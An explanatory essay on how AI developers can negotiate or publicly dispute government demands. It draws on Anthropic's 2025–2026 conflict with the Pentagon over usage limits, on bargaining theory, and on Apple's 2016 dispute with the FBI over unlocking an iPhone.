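# Public confrontation or quiet negotiation when AI developers disagree with governments

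## What can a developer do when a government asks for something it considers unsafe?

Governments and AI developers sometimes disagree about how governments may use the models they buy. In the autumn of 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Anthropic's Claude models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

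Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal missions reliably without human supervision, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. Pentagon leaders answered that no supplier should hold a veto over the armed forces. President Trump later made a constitutional version of their argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), stating that public trust in the military rests on a chain of command and accountability. That chain, which does not include contractors, runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission.

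A company in Anthropic's position can comply, negotiate privately, argue publicly, sue or stop selling. Its employees have choices of their own. How much any of this achieves depends partly on who holds the contract.

### How a model reaches a government

The simplest route is a direct contract. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

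Many models reach governments through other companies. An integrator builds a finished system out of other firms' components, and the defence software company Palantir is the best-known example. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described an arrangement for the government to use Claude inside one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, which ran on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Cloud providers also make their own agreements with the military. AWS and Microsoft were among the seven companies that The Next Web counted on the Pentagon's classified networks.

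A developer that objects to how an agency wants to use its model may have no contract with that agency. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, points out that a developer with a direct contract has different leverage from one whose model sits inside another company's platform. In the second case, a separate commercial agreement between the two companies may determine how the model is used in the field. Tillipman concludes that nobody can judge whether a company's "red lines" are enforceable without knowing which contract structure applies.

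### Usage limits and any-lawful-use clauses

A usage limit is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of a developer's model, and is separate from any technical safeguards the developer builds. For commercial customers, Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values, runs software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The military version, Claude Gov, had far more limited technical safeguards, and its monitoring software only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly what the Pentagon did with the model. The policy was also looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations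 and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a product for any purpose the law permits. In a January 9 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines.

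Under such a clause, the developer loses the right to forbid any lawful use, which matters most where the law is old or doesn't cover the use. It also loses its say over what "lawful" means. Tillipman notes that when a contract sets its limits by citing statutes and military policy, the government is the first to interpret those limits, and often the only one to do so at the moment of use. A company that reads the law differently can dispute the government's interpretation, but a ruling may come months or years later.

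It is less clear whether the clause also covers technical safeguards, such as training or filters that make a model decline a lawful request. Hegseth's memorandum directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman thinks those words can reasonably cover refusals by the model as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the civilian government, was more explicit in its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Venable's briefing, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), cites an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose", whatever the seller's commercial licence provided. Another law-firm briefing, Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure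 and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), cites a ban on systems that refuse work because of the contractor's "discretionary policies".

### Customer, regulator and compelling power

A company's freedom to refuse depends on the capacity in which the government is asking.

A state customer, meaning a government body that buys or licenses the product, may go elsewhere, and the company may decline to sell before any contract exists. The federal judge who heard Anthropic's suit in San Francisco was careful to preserve the government's freedom to choose. Her March order in Anthropic's favour did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier (Lin, 2026).

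A developer will find it harder to refuse once a contract is under way. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, notes that the standard federal procurement rules require a contractor to keep working during a dispute. A company that stops work is probably in breach, and officials record its conduct in a performance file that they consult before awarding later contracts. Much of the reporting on military AI deals suggests they are "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules. In that case, Tillipman writes, the company has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated at the start.

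A regulator sets rules for companies whether or not they sell to the state. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports, for instance, that in June 2026 President Trump authorised the National Security Agency to decide which advanced models count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a review of them before release. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can legally decline. If the review were mandatory, a developer that objected could not simply refuse, though it could lobby, sue or keep the model off the market.

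A government can also compel a particular firm through a court order or a statute. Trope explains that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept national defence contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. Some compulsory demands also carry a gag order, which legally bans the company from revealing that the demand exists or what it contains, so the company cannot take its case to the public.

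In practice officials combine the government's roles as customer and regulator. Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might exclude it from defence work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. NSPM-11, issued in June, instructs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to terminate contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers. Each termination is a customer's decision, but because the instruction applies to every national security agency, it works much like a regulation for any firm that wants the government's business.

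### The courses open to a company and its staff

The economist Albert Hirschman proposed in 1970 that people dissatisfied with an organisation have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to try to change it, which he called voice. He was writing about customers, members and citizens, but the terms also fit a supplier that disagrees with its customer.

| Who acts | Course | Exit or voice | What it involves |
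|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Comply | Neither | Accept the term and supply the model |
| Company | Negotiate quietly | Voice | Bargain while both sides keep the demand and the disagreement private |
| Company | Dispute publicly | Voice | Take the disagreement to the press, the public or Congress |
| Company | Sue | Voice | Ask a court to block the demand or a penalty, usually in the open |
| Company | Withdraw | Exit | Decline the contract, end it or let it lapse |
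| Staff | Object internally | Voice | Petition managers or refuse an assignment |
| Staff | Resign | Exit, and voice if the person gives reasons publicly | Leave the company |
| Staff | Blow the whistle | Voice | Disclose conduct they believe wrong to an authority, Congress or the press |

Exit and voice affect each other, because a customer listens more closely to a supplier it would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic was the only developer whose models were available in the military's classified systems, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), and the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. Yet Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as expecting at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". If a rival will supply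 models for the disputed use, withdrawing may end only the company's own part in it.

The timing of an exit also matters. After more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage, Google fulfilled the contract and then declined to seek follow-on work. In Trope's account, Google probably had no right to cancel, and waiting for the contract to end let it leave without a breach. The episode fits two rows of the table, since employees used voice and Google then used exit.

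Companies also combine these approaches. Anthropic exchanged draft contract language with the Pentagon by email from December 2025 to March 2026, argued its case in public during the same months, offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and then sued. The order of steps can matter, because a negotiator who states a position openly may lose standing with its own public if it later backs down, an effect known as an audience cost. Private talks can still continue after a dispute becomes public. The Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic just after announcing its penalties, and an official wrote that "we are very close here".

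Developers can also object through formal comment procedures. After companies objected to GSA's March draft, the agency published a revision in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that the revision replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one restricted to the purposes and scope of the particular contract. GSA took further comments and issued a policy on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy included changes that some industry groups had requested and took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Because the entire industry could object on the record, no company had to confront its customer alone. The Pentagon appears to have offered no comparable procedure before Hegseth issued his memorandum, which mentions none.

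### What counts as success

Every case is judged by two outcomes. The policy outcome is what happened to the disputed practice or rule. The government may have dropped its demand, narrowed it, or got what it wanted from this company or another. The company outcome is what happened to the firm, including its contracts, revenue, legal position and ability to recruit.

A developer can protect its own usage limit without changing government policy. It might keep its model out of a surveillance programme, lose the contract, and see the programme continue on a competitor's model. By contrast, GSA revised its proposed rule in June with no visible penalty for anyone who had asked for the change.

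Results also depend on when they are measured. In August 2026 Judge Lin struck down a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

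A policy change that follows a dispute may not have been caused by it. Hegseth ordered any-lawful-use language into all AI contracts seven weeks before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, so the spread of that clause can't be attributed to the collapse. NSPM-11, issued three months after the collapse, includes a passage on companies that might disable military systems. That passage looks like a reaction to the dispute, but an administration already committed to any lawful use could have written it anyway.

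### Why the known cases mislead

Quiet negotiation leaves little trace when it works. The contracts that the Pentagon signed with four developers in July 2025 stayed out of public view until *The Intercept*, a news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle published his account in September 2026, fourteen months after the signing, from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. If one of those companies had privately talked the Pentagon out of a dangerous use during that time, or had privately given in, outsiders would have had no easy way to find out. The best evidence about private bargaining therefore comes from negotiations that failed. Amodei's emails are known in such detail because they became part of the record in Anthropic's lawsuit.

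When companies keep the results of private talks to themselves, outsiders can't tell how often those talks succeed. Suppose ten companies receive the same demand and all begin by negotiating privately. Six get acceptable terms, two give in, and none of these eight announces anything. The other two go public; one keeps its usage limit and the other loses its contract. Outsiders see two disputes and one success. If only two of the eight had got acceptable terms and six had given in, the success rate of private talks would have been two in ten instead of six in ten, but outsiders would have seen the same thing.

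Companies also choose a method to suit their circumstances. A firm with a scarce product and plenty of other customers can survive a public fight that would ruin a small contractor dependent on Pentagon money. If the stronger firm wins, its strength may explain the result better than its publicity does. But companies also tend to go public after private talks have gone badly, so they face more stubborn officials, which makes publicity look less effective than it is. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

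There are also too few cases to average out their differences. Apple faced a court order in 2016, Google faced a customer and its own staff, several telecom and internet companies faced secret legal demands, and Anthropic faced a customer that also threatened compulsion. Counting wins and losses would reveal very little. Tracing what officials in each dispute had decided before anyone went public, what they changed afterwards, and what reasons they gave at the time can reveal more. The court record makes this possible for Anthropic, but much of the relevant text is still redacted for the developers that signed without a dispute.

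## When does going public help a negotiator?

Few companies have fought a government customer openly, but economists and political scientists have studied how publicity affects negotiations since the 1950s, mostly with wage talks, treaties and military crises in mind. Their work gives a negotiator reasons both to speak out and to keep quiet.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he calls $16,000 his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who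 knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Many negotiators can strengthen their position by staking their reputation on it. Schelling's example is a union leader who persuades members before wage talks that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. If he then accepts $1.60, he may lose his job, and because management knows this, it has a reason to offer more. Similarly, a chief executive who announces a usage limit would be embarrassed in front of staff and customers if she dropped it.

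The pledge works only if the other side understands it and the public can see both the opening position and the final outcome. This seriously weakens pledges about military AI contracts, many of which are secret or heavily redacted. If a developer publicly promises a limit and then signs a contract the public can't read, it risks little by dropping the limit.

Schelling also thought that a pledge is more credible when it rests on a principle. A union can't convincingly claim that it will accept nothing below $2.07½, but it can defend a rule, such as profit sharing, that happens to produce that figure. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses to support mass surveillance of Americans has a firmer position than one that wants to cap the number of searches.

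In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled how a crisis between two states develops over time. At each moment, each leader decides whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down carries an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who cares little about the issue therefore does best to back down early, so the longer a leader stands firm, the stronger the evidence that the leader is serious. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. By the same reasoning, a company with an attentive workforce and customer base might outlast a much larger opponent, provided that the opponent's own public cares less.

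### Bringing in allies

Publicity can also change who takes part. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiator as sitting at two tables. The foreign counterpart sits at one, and the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who must accept any deal sit at the other. The negotiator's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that the people at home would accept. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set gives a negotiator leverage, since she can truthfully say that her side would reject anything worse, but it also makes deadlock more likely.

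Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Within each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had not been able to win the argument alone. A negotiator may find, in Putnam's phrase, "silent allies at his opponent's domestic table". American negotiators sometimes even invited their counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports.

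A developer that openly objects to a surveillance programme it supplies could hope for similar allies, because its objection gives an argument to officials and members of Congress who already doubt the programme. Political scientists call this outside lobbying when it is done deliberately. In his 1998 book *Outside Lobbying*, Ken Kollman described using it to show policymakers how much their constituents care about an issue and to make more constituents care.

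Whether going public wins a negotiator allies on the other side depends on how that side is divided. In some negotiations, its members want the same thing and differ only over how much to risk for it. Few of them will then sympathise with outside pressure, and a hard-line faction can make agreement more difficult. In others, members disagree about the policy itself, and outside pressure can help one group prevail. An AI company's choice of argument may determine which situation it faces. Officials who disagree about domestic surveillance could still unite against giving a supplier a veto over the armed forces.

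The wider public may also be less willing to compromise than the negotiators. Politicising an issue often draws in people who have little to lose if talks fail, and Putnam thought this had reduced both sides' flexibility over the Panama Canal treaty. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in the hope that public support would help get the Treaty of Versailles ratified, but the Senate still refused to ratify it.

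### When both sides pledge

Suppose the seller of Schelling's house would part with it for $15,000, and he too has made a $5,000 bet, that he won't accept less than $19,000. Any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would have left both men better off without the bets, but now no price does, so the sale fails. At $17,500, for instance, the buyer would pay $22,500 including his forfeit, and the seller would keep only $12,500.

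Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed in 2005 why sensible negotiators might reach a stalemate by committing themselves in public. In their model, a public commitment made before talks brings leverage, so each side does better by making one whatever the other does. But when both would suffer about equally for breaking their word, they make incompatible demands, and each ends up worse off than if neither had made a commitment. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Leventoğlu and Tarar saw secret talks as a way out. Schelling had already suggested that two parties who fear such a stalemate may agree to bargain in secret.

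An audience can also encourage posturing. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith modelled negotiators whose employers are unsure how skilled they are. If the employers can watch the bargaining, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look capable, which makes delay or failure more likely. They have less reason to do this if the employers see only the result.

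Open talks can also help the side making the offers. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* models a negotiator for a group whose members may end the talks if they see the other side reject an offer. This makes the other side more reluctant to reject offers, so the negotiator can ask for more. A developer whose staff or board might insist on ending talks after a refusal could benefit in the same way, as long as the customer wants to keep working with it.

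Once both sides have committed themselves, they need a way to make concessions without seeming to back down. One side can reinterpret a pledge, its own or its opponent's, so that a concession seems consistent with it, a technique Schelling called "casuistry." A clause that restates existing surveillance law might work, because the company could describe it as a limit and the government could describe it as allowing lawful use. But the side that wins a concession has to keep fairly quiet about it, because the other side won't concede if it expects its concession to be publicized as a surrender.

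### What secrecy makes possible

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) uses a model to show that a private threat can move its target as effectively as a public one. In the model, both the side making a threat and the side receiving it have an audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one because the threatener can drop it without embarrassment. But it is also easier to obey, because the target's public never sees the retreat, and this can make up for the lost credibility.

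In a closed meeting, an official may accept a developer's usage limit that he would have to reject once newspapers had described it as a test of who commands the military. By negotiating privately, the developer gives up some pressure but makes it easier for the official to change his mind.

Secrecy also protects deals that the public might have good reason to oppose. Putnam mentions the arms-for-hostages bargain between the United States and Iran, which both governments seem to have favoured but which collapsed as soon as it became public. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, described a trade-off in which openness helps citizens hold officials to account but may damage the bargaining.

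A weaker party may also need publicity for protection. Schelling noticed that some threats "cannot stand publicity", especially threats to punish someone over a matter unrelated to the talks. A company that receives such a threat in private may be safer once others know of it, but not if officials are willing to make the threat openly.

### Do audiences punish a retreat?

The argument for going public depends heavily on audience costs, and researchers disagree about how much these matter. Critics who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any. Leaders tended to avoid threats that would clearly commit them, and their publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader had kept his word. Statistical studies of military disputes found that democracies are no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs, contrary to Fearon's expectation.

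Defenders of the theory reply that such costs are hard to see when they work, because leaders who expect punishment for backing down will avoid doing so, and few will ever be punished. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to get around this problem by estimating the costs from a model of how countries behave in disputes. They found that higher audience costs make a country stand firm and push its opponent to back down, as Fearon's theory predicts. They also found that countries with higher costs start more disputes, because they expect to benefit from this advantage.

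Experiments offer more direct evidence, though about imagined crises. Michael Tomz reported in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats in International Crises* tested how threats affect an opponent's expectations by asking 1,203 US citizens to judge how likely countries were to stand firm. Both private and public threats made respondents expect more resolve, with public threats having a slightly larger effect.

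The size of the penalty also varies with circumstances. Trager found in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that party cues strongly affect how much a president stands to lose. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the assumption that leaders who compromise publicly must be penalized for it, and points to the advantage of proposing the compromise oneself. Other researchers have separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for getting into a conflict at all. Investors who dislike any quarrel with the government might impose that second penalty on a company as soon as it speaks out.

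These tests all concern states. A company could face larger audience costs than a president because its staff can resign and its customers can cancel, while voters can't easily punish a president between elections. Its audience costs could also be much smaller if few customers follow the dispute. The experimental evidence gives a developer some reason to expect that a public pledge will be believed, but little reason to expect it to be far more persuasive than a firm private refusal.

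### When a company bargains with a state

A company negotiating with a government can usually walk away, as either side can in treaty talks between governments, but the government may control much besides the contract. Schelling described tariff talks on cheese and cars in which one country threatens to raise an unrelated tariff. The other country can protect itself by sending representatives authorized to discuss only the tariffs under negotiation. A developer whose customer is also its regulator lacks this defence, and only a court or Congress might keep unrelated penalties out of the negotiation.

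Retaliation can also hurt the state, particularly if it depends on the company's product. Punishing a company that has already refused brings back neither the product nor the concession, so a government that considered only this one dispute might let the matter drop. But other suppliers are watching how the government responds, and officials who let one public refusal pass may expect more. Punishing a private refusal does less to deter other suppliers. Deterrence is the main reason to expect more retaliation after a public dispute than after quiet talks, although publicity can also restrain officials who fear a judge or a hostile committee hearing.

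States can bind themselves in ways that companies can't. Schelling pointed out that an official who negotiates under a law has a firm position that everyone can see. An order covering all suppliers has a similar effect. When Hegseth required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, he made it harder to grant one company an exception, since the others could ask for the same.

### A worked example

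These numbers are invented to show how the considerations fit together. A company values its usage limit at V = 100. Retaliation would subtract L = 60. A public stand adds G = 15 in goodwill among staff and customers, whether or not the company gets the limit. Failing to get the limit, with no retaliation or goodwill, counts as zero.

Quiet talks have a 0.30 probability of winning the limit and a 0.05 probability of bringing retaliation, so their expected value is (0.30 × 100) − (0.05 × 60) = 27. A public dispute has a 0.40 probability of winning but a 0.50 probability of bringing retaliation, so its expected value is (0.40 × 100) − (0.50 × 60) + 15 = 25. Quiet talks are therefore the slightly better choice for the company.

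To get a general rule, subtract the value of quiet talks from the value of a public dispute. Going public pays if

(difference in success) × V + G > (difference in retaliation) × L.

Here the left side is 0.10 × 100 + 15 = 25 and the right side is 0.45 × 60 = 27. Small changes reverse the answer:

| Invented case | Chance of success | Chance of retaliation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet talks | 0.30 | 0.05 | 27 |
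| Public dispute | 0.40 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Public dispute, better odds of winning | 0.45 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Public dispute, less retaliation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 31 |

Going public breaks even when it has a 42% chance of success. No executive could estimate that chance to within two percentage points, so two well-informed people could reasonably disagree about what the company should do.

The company can also start with quiet talks and go public if they fail. Suppose officials who have already refused in private are harder to move, so the chance of public success falls to 0.30. A public dispute is then worth 30 − 30 + 15 = 15, which is still better than giving up. Because quiet talks fail seven times in ten, the option to go public later adds 0.70 × 15 = 10.5 to the value of starting quietly and raises it to 37.5. A company could therefore be right to begin in private and go public later, even if a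 public dispute is less likely to succeed by then than it was at the start.

### When a rival accepts the terms

If a competitor accepts the terms that a company refused, the company is less likely to get the terms it wants, whether it negotiates publicly or quietly. Putnam argued that the less a side loses from having no agreement, the fewer agreements it will accept, and a government with another willing supplier loses little if talks with the first one fail.

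Suppose the chances of success fall by half, to 0.15 for quiet talks and 0.20 for a public dispute, while the chances of retaliation stay the same. Quiet talks are then worth 15 − 3 = 12 and a public dispute 20 − 30 + 15 = 5. The gap in favour of quiet talks grows from 2 to 7, because halving both success rates also halves the public dispute's advantage in success. The rival may also make retaliation more likely, since the customer can now punish the company without running short of models. If the chance of retaliation after a public dispute rises to 0.60, the dispute is worth −1, and the company would do slightly better to give up its limit in silence. Competitors who publicly refuse the same terms would have the opposite effect, because failure to reach a deal would then do the customer more harm.

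The rival's concession may also increase the company's goodwill among some customers and engineers, which favors going public. If G rises from 15 to 25, with retaliation back at 0.50, the public dispute is worth 15 and again beats quiet talks. The company would then benefit from going public even though it would fail to win the usage limit four times out of five.

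## What did Apple gain by fighting the FBI in public?

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, and Apple refused in an open letter to its customers. Six weeks later the government dropped its demand because an outside company had found a way in. Apple never wrote the software the judge had ordered, but this was partly due to events inside the FBI that began before Apple published its letter.

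### From routine help to refusal

The phone belonged to San Bernardino County's health department, which had issued it to an employee, Syed Rizwan Farook. On December 2, 2015, Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people. Both died the same day in a shoot-out with police. The FBI found the phone while carrying out a search warrant, and the county consented to a search of it, but nobody knew the passcode.

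Apple cooperated at first. It handed over the data it held, and its engineers suggested ways to recover more. The FBI obtained several backups that the phone had sent to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but the latest was from October 19, six weeks before the attack. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California wrote in its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) that investigators couldn't trigger a new automatic backup because the county had reset the account's password in the hours after the attack.

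For years Apple had also obeyed court orders to extract data from locked phones running older software, and prosecutors pointed out that it had disputed none of them until 2015. That October James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, asked on his own initiative whether the law allowed him to issue such an order, and Apple then argued that it did not. The question affected many more phones than Farook's. Good Morning America reported from unsealed court records that Apple had received at least 15 requests to unlock iPhones in five months.

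### What the judge told Apple to build

Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. On February 16 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted their request without first hearing from Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) listed three things that Apple's help had to achieve:

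- disable the function that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes;
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand;
- remove the delays that the software imposed between guesses.

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 combinations, so a computer could try them all once those obstacles were removed. Pym suggested that Apple write a version of its operating system that would run only on Farook's phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI tried passcodes remotely. Apple had five business days to object.

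In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple called the software "too dangerous to create" and compared it to a master key. Prosecutors replied that the software would work on only one phone, that Apple could destroy it afterwards, and that it would never have to leave the company. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) quoted its engineer Erik Neuenschwander, who estimated that adapting the finished software to another phone of the same model would take only minutes.

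The engineer's point doesn't quite support the master-key comparison, because each copy would still have needed Apple's signature for the particular phone. A thief who stole only the software couldn't have opened millions of others. Apple's argument about repetition was better. FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts for help with other phones, and Manhattan's district attorney spoke of thousands. Apple would then have had to keep the tool and use it routinely, giving thieves and foreign governments a lasting reason to try to get it.

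The two sides also disagreed about what a court could require of a third party. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the same Act that made a telephone company help install a device recording the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the case, whether the burden was reasonable and whether the help was necessary. Prosecutors argued that the order to Apple met all three tests, since Apple wrote the software that blocked the search and only Apple could sign a replacement. They accused Apple of protecting its marketing strategy and of letting its technology, rather than the law, determine what investigators could see. Apple answered that the telephone company already used such devices itself, whereas Apple would have to create a product it found offensive. It added that Congress had considered requiring this kind of help and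 declined.

### Who took the dispute to the public?

The government publicized the case before Apple did. The *New York Times* reported that Apple had asked the FBI to file its application under seal, but that the government filed it openly. Apple published its letter the day the judge issued the order. The case therefore can't show what would have happened if Apple had gone public first, or if both sides had argued before the judge in private.

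Apple tried to widen the dispute once it was public. On February 22, chief executive Tim Cook asked the government to move the argument to Congress (Zillman, 2016, *Apple’s Tim Cook Says the iPhone Encryption Debate Should Shift to Congress*). Apple also had the kind of allies inside the administration that Putnam described. Its reply brief quoted Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, who had just said he was not "a believer in backdoors".

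Apple's letter did little to win those allies. In 2015, the Obama administration had already given up seeking a law on encryption. That August, Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, told colleagues by email that Congress was hostile to the idea but that a terrorist attack might change its mood.

### How the case ended

On February 29 Orenstein ruled for Apple in Brooklyn, holding that the All Writs Act did not authorize the order prosecutors wanted. Apple could already unlock the older phone in that case, so his reasoning also weakened the legal basis for the California order, though it did not bind Pym. The government appealed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* records that in April, before any ruling, prosecutors told the court that someone had supplied the passcode.

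The California case never reached its March 22 hearing. The day before, prosecutors told Judge Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. On March 28 they reported success and asked her to cancel the order.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what happened inside the FBI in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). One technical unit handled evidence for criminal cases and led the work on Farook's phone, while another had hacking tools for national security work. The second unit's chief said nobody asked for his help until a managers' meeting on February 11, two days after Comey told Congress the FBI couldn't get in. He then contacted a vendor he knew was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. The vendor came forward on March 16 and demonstrated its method on March 20.

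The Inspector General found that the FBI's statements to Congress and the court were accurate when officials made them, because the FBI did not yet have a working method to unlock the phone. But he found that the criminal unit had not pursued every option before telling prosecutors that only Apple could help. The unit's chief was unhappy when the vendor succeeded, and asked his colleague why he had brought it in. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, worried that the chief had kept quiet about a solution to win a ruling against Apple, though the Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden one. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the vendor had developed the method without prompting.

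EFF (2018), a digital-rights group, took the findings as support for its view that the FBI wanted a precedent more than it wanted the phone. The unit chief's reaction and Comey's plans for future cases fit that view better than the conduct of the colleague who called the vendor does. The FBI wanted both, but people within it differed in how much they wanted each. The phone turned out to hold only work information and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), but investigators could not have known that beforehand.

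Apple's resistance mattered because it caused enough delay that Apple never had to create the software. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). If the engineers had started on the day of the order, they would have finished between March 1 and March 15, just before the vendor came forward. But the delay came from Apple's legal challenge, and a challenge under seal might have gained just as much time. The FBI's call to the vendor came before the open letter or at about the same time, so the letter can hardly have prompted it.

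### What the fight left unsettled

No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act lets a judge make a company write software to bypass its own security. Orenstein's ruling remained a single magistrate judge's opinion. In April 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill that would have required companies to give courts readable data or the help needed to obtain it. The bill never came to a vote. Apple's campaign may have contributed to that, but Congress had already been unwilling to pass such a law the year before.

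Neither side clearly won public opinion, and the wording of poll questions evidently affected which side led. The Pew Research Center found in February 2016 that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone to help the investigation, while 38 percent thought it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month asked whether people agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the order, and 46 percent did, while 35 percent did not.

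The commercial evidence is no clearer, and it cannot show whether the dispute won or lost Apple any customers. Apple's share price rose by roughly 9 percent between the order and the government's withdrawal, but the wider US market rose nearly as much. iPhone sales fell to about 51 million in the first three months of 2016, from 61 million a year earlier, when demand had been unusually strong after Apple introduced larger phones. Sales in China were also weakening.

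### What Apple did more quietly

Apple could read the San Bernardino backups because it held the keys. In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had planned to let users encrypt their iCloud backups so that Apple could not read them, and had told the FBI about the plan. The FBI objected, and Apple dropped it. Reuters relied on current and former FBI officials and Apple employees, and could not establish exactly why Apple dropped the plan. One former employee said that Apple had decided not to "poke the bear" again after 2016. Another suggested that Apple may have feared locking customers out of their own data.

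If the first explanation is right, the public fight made Apple more cautious in private, and the FBI kept its ability to get iCloud backups from Apple, which was more useful than access to one phone. By Apple's count, US authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content from about 6,000 accounts in the first half of 2019. Few people knew that Apple had considered ending this access, so Apple could leave it in place without being criticized for backing down.

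Apple finally introduced the stronger encryption at the end of 2022 as Advanced Data Protection. Users have to switch it on, and TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe* cited a *Washington Post* report that most never do. The FBI said it was deeply concerned, but no US law required Apple to ask permission.

### The secret British notice

On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by the new feature. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators and comes with a gag order.

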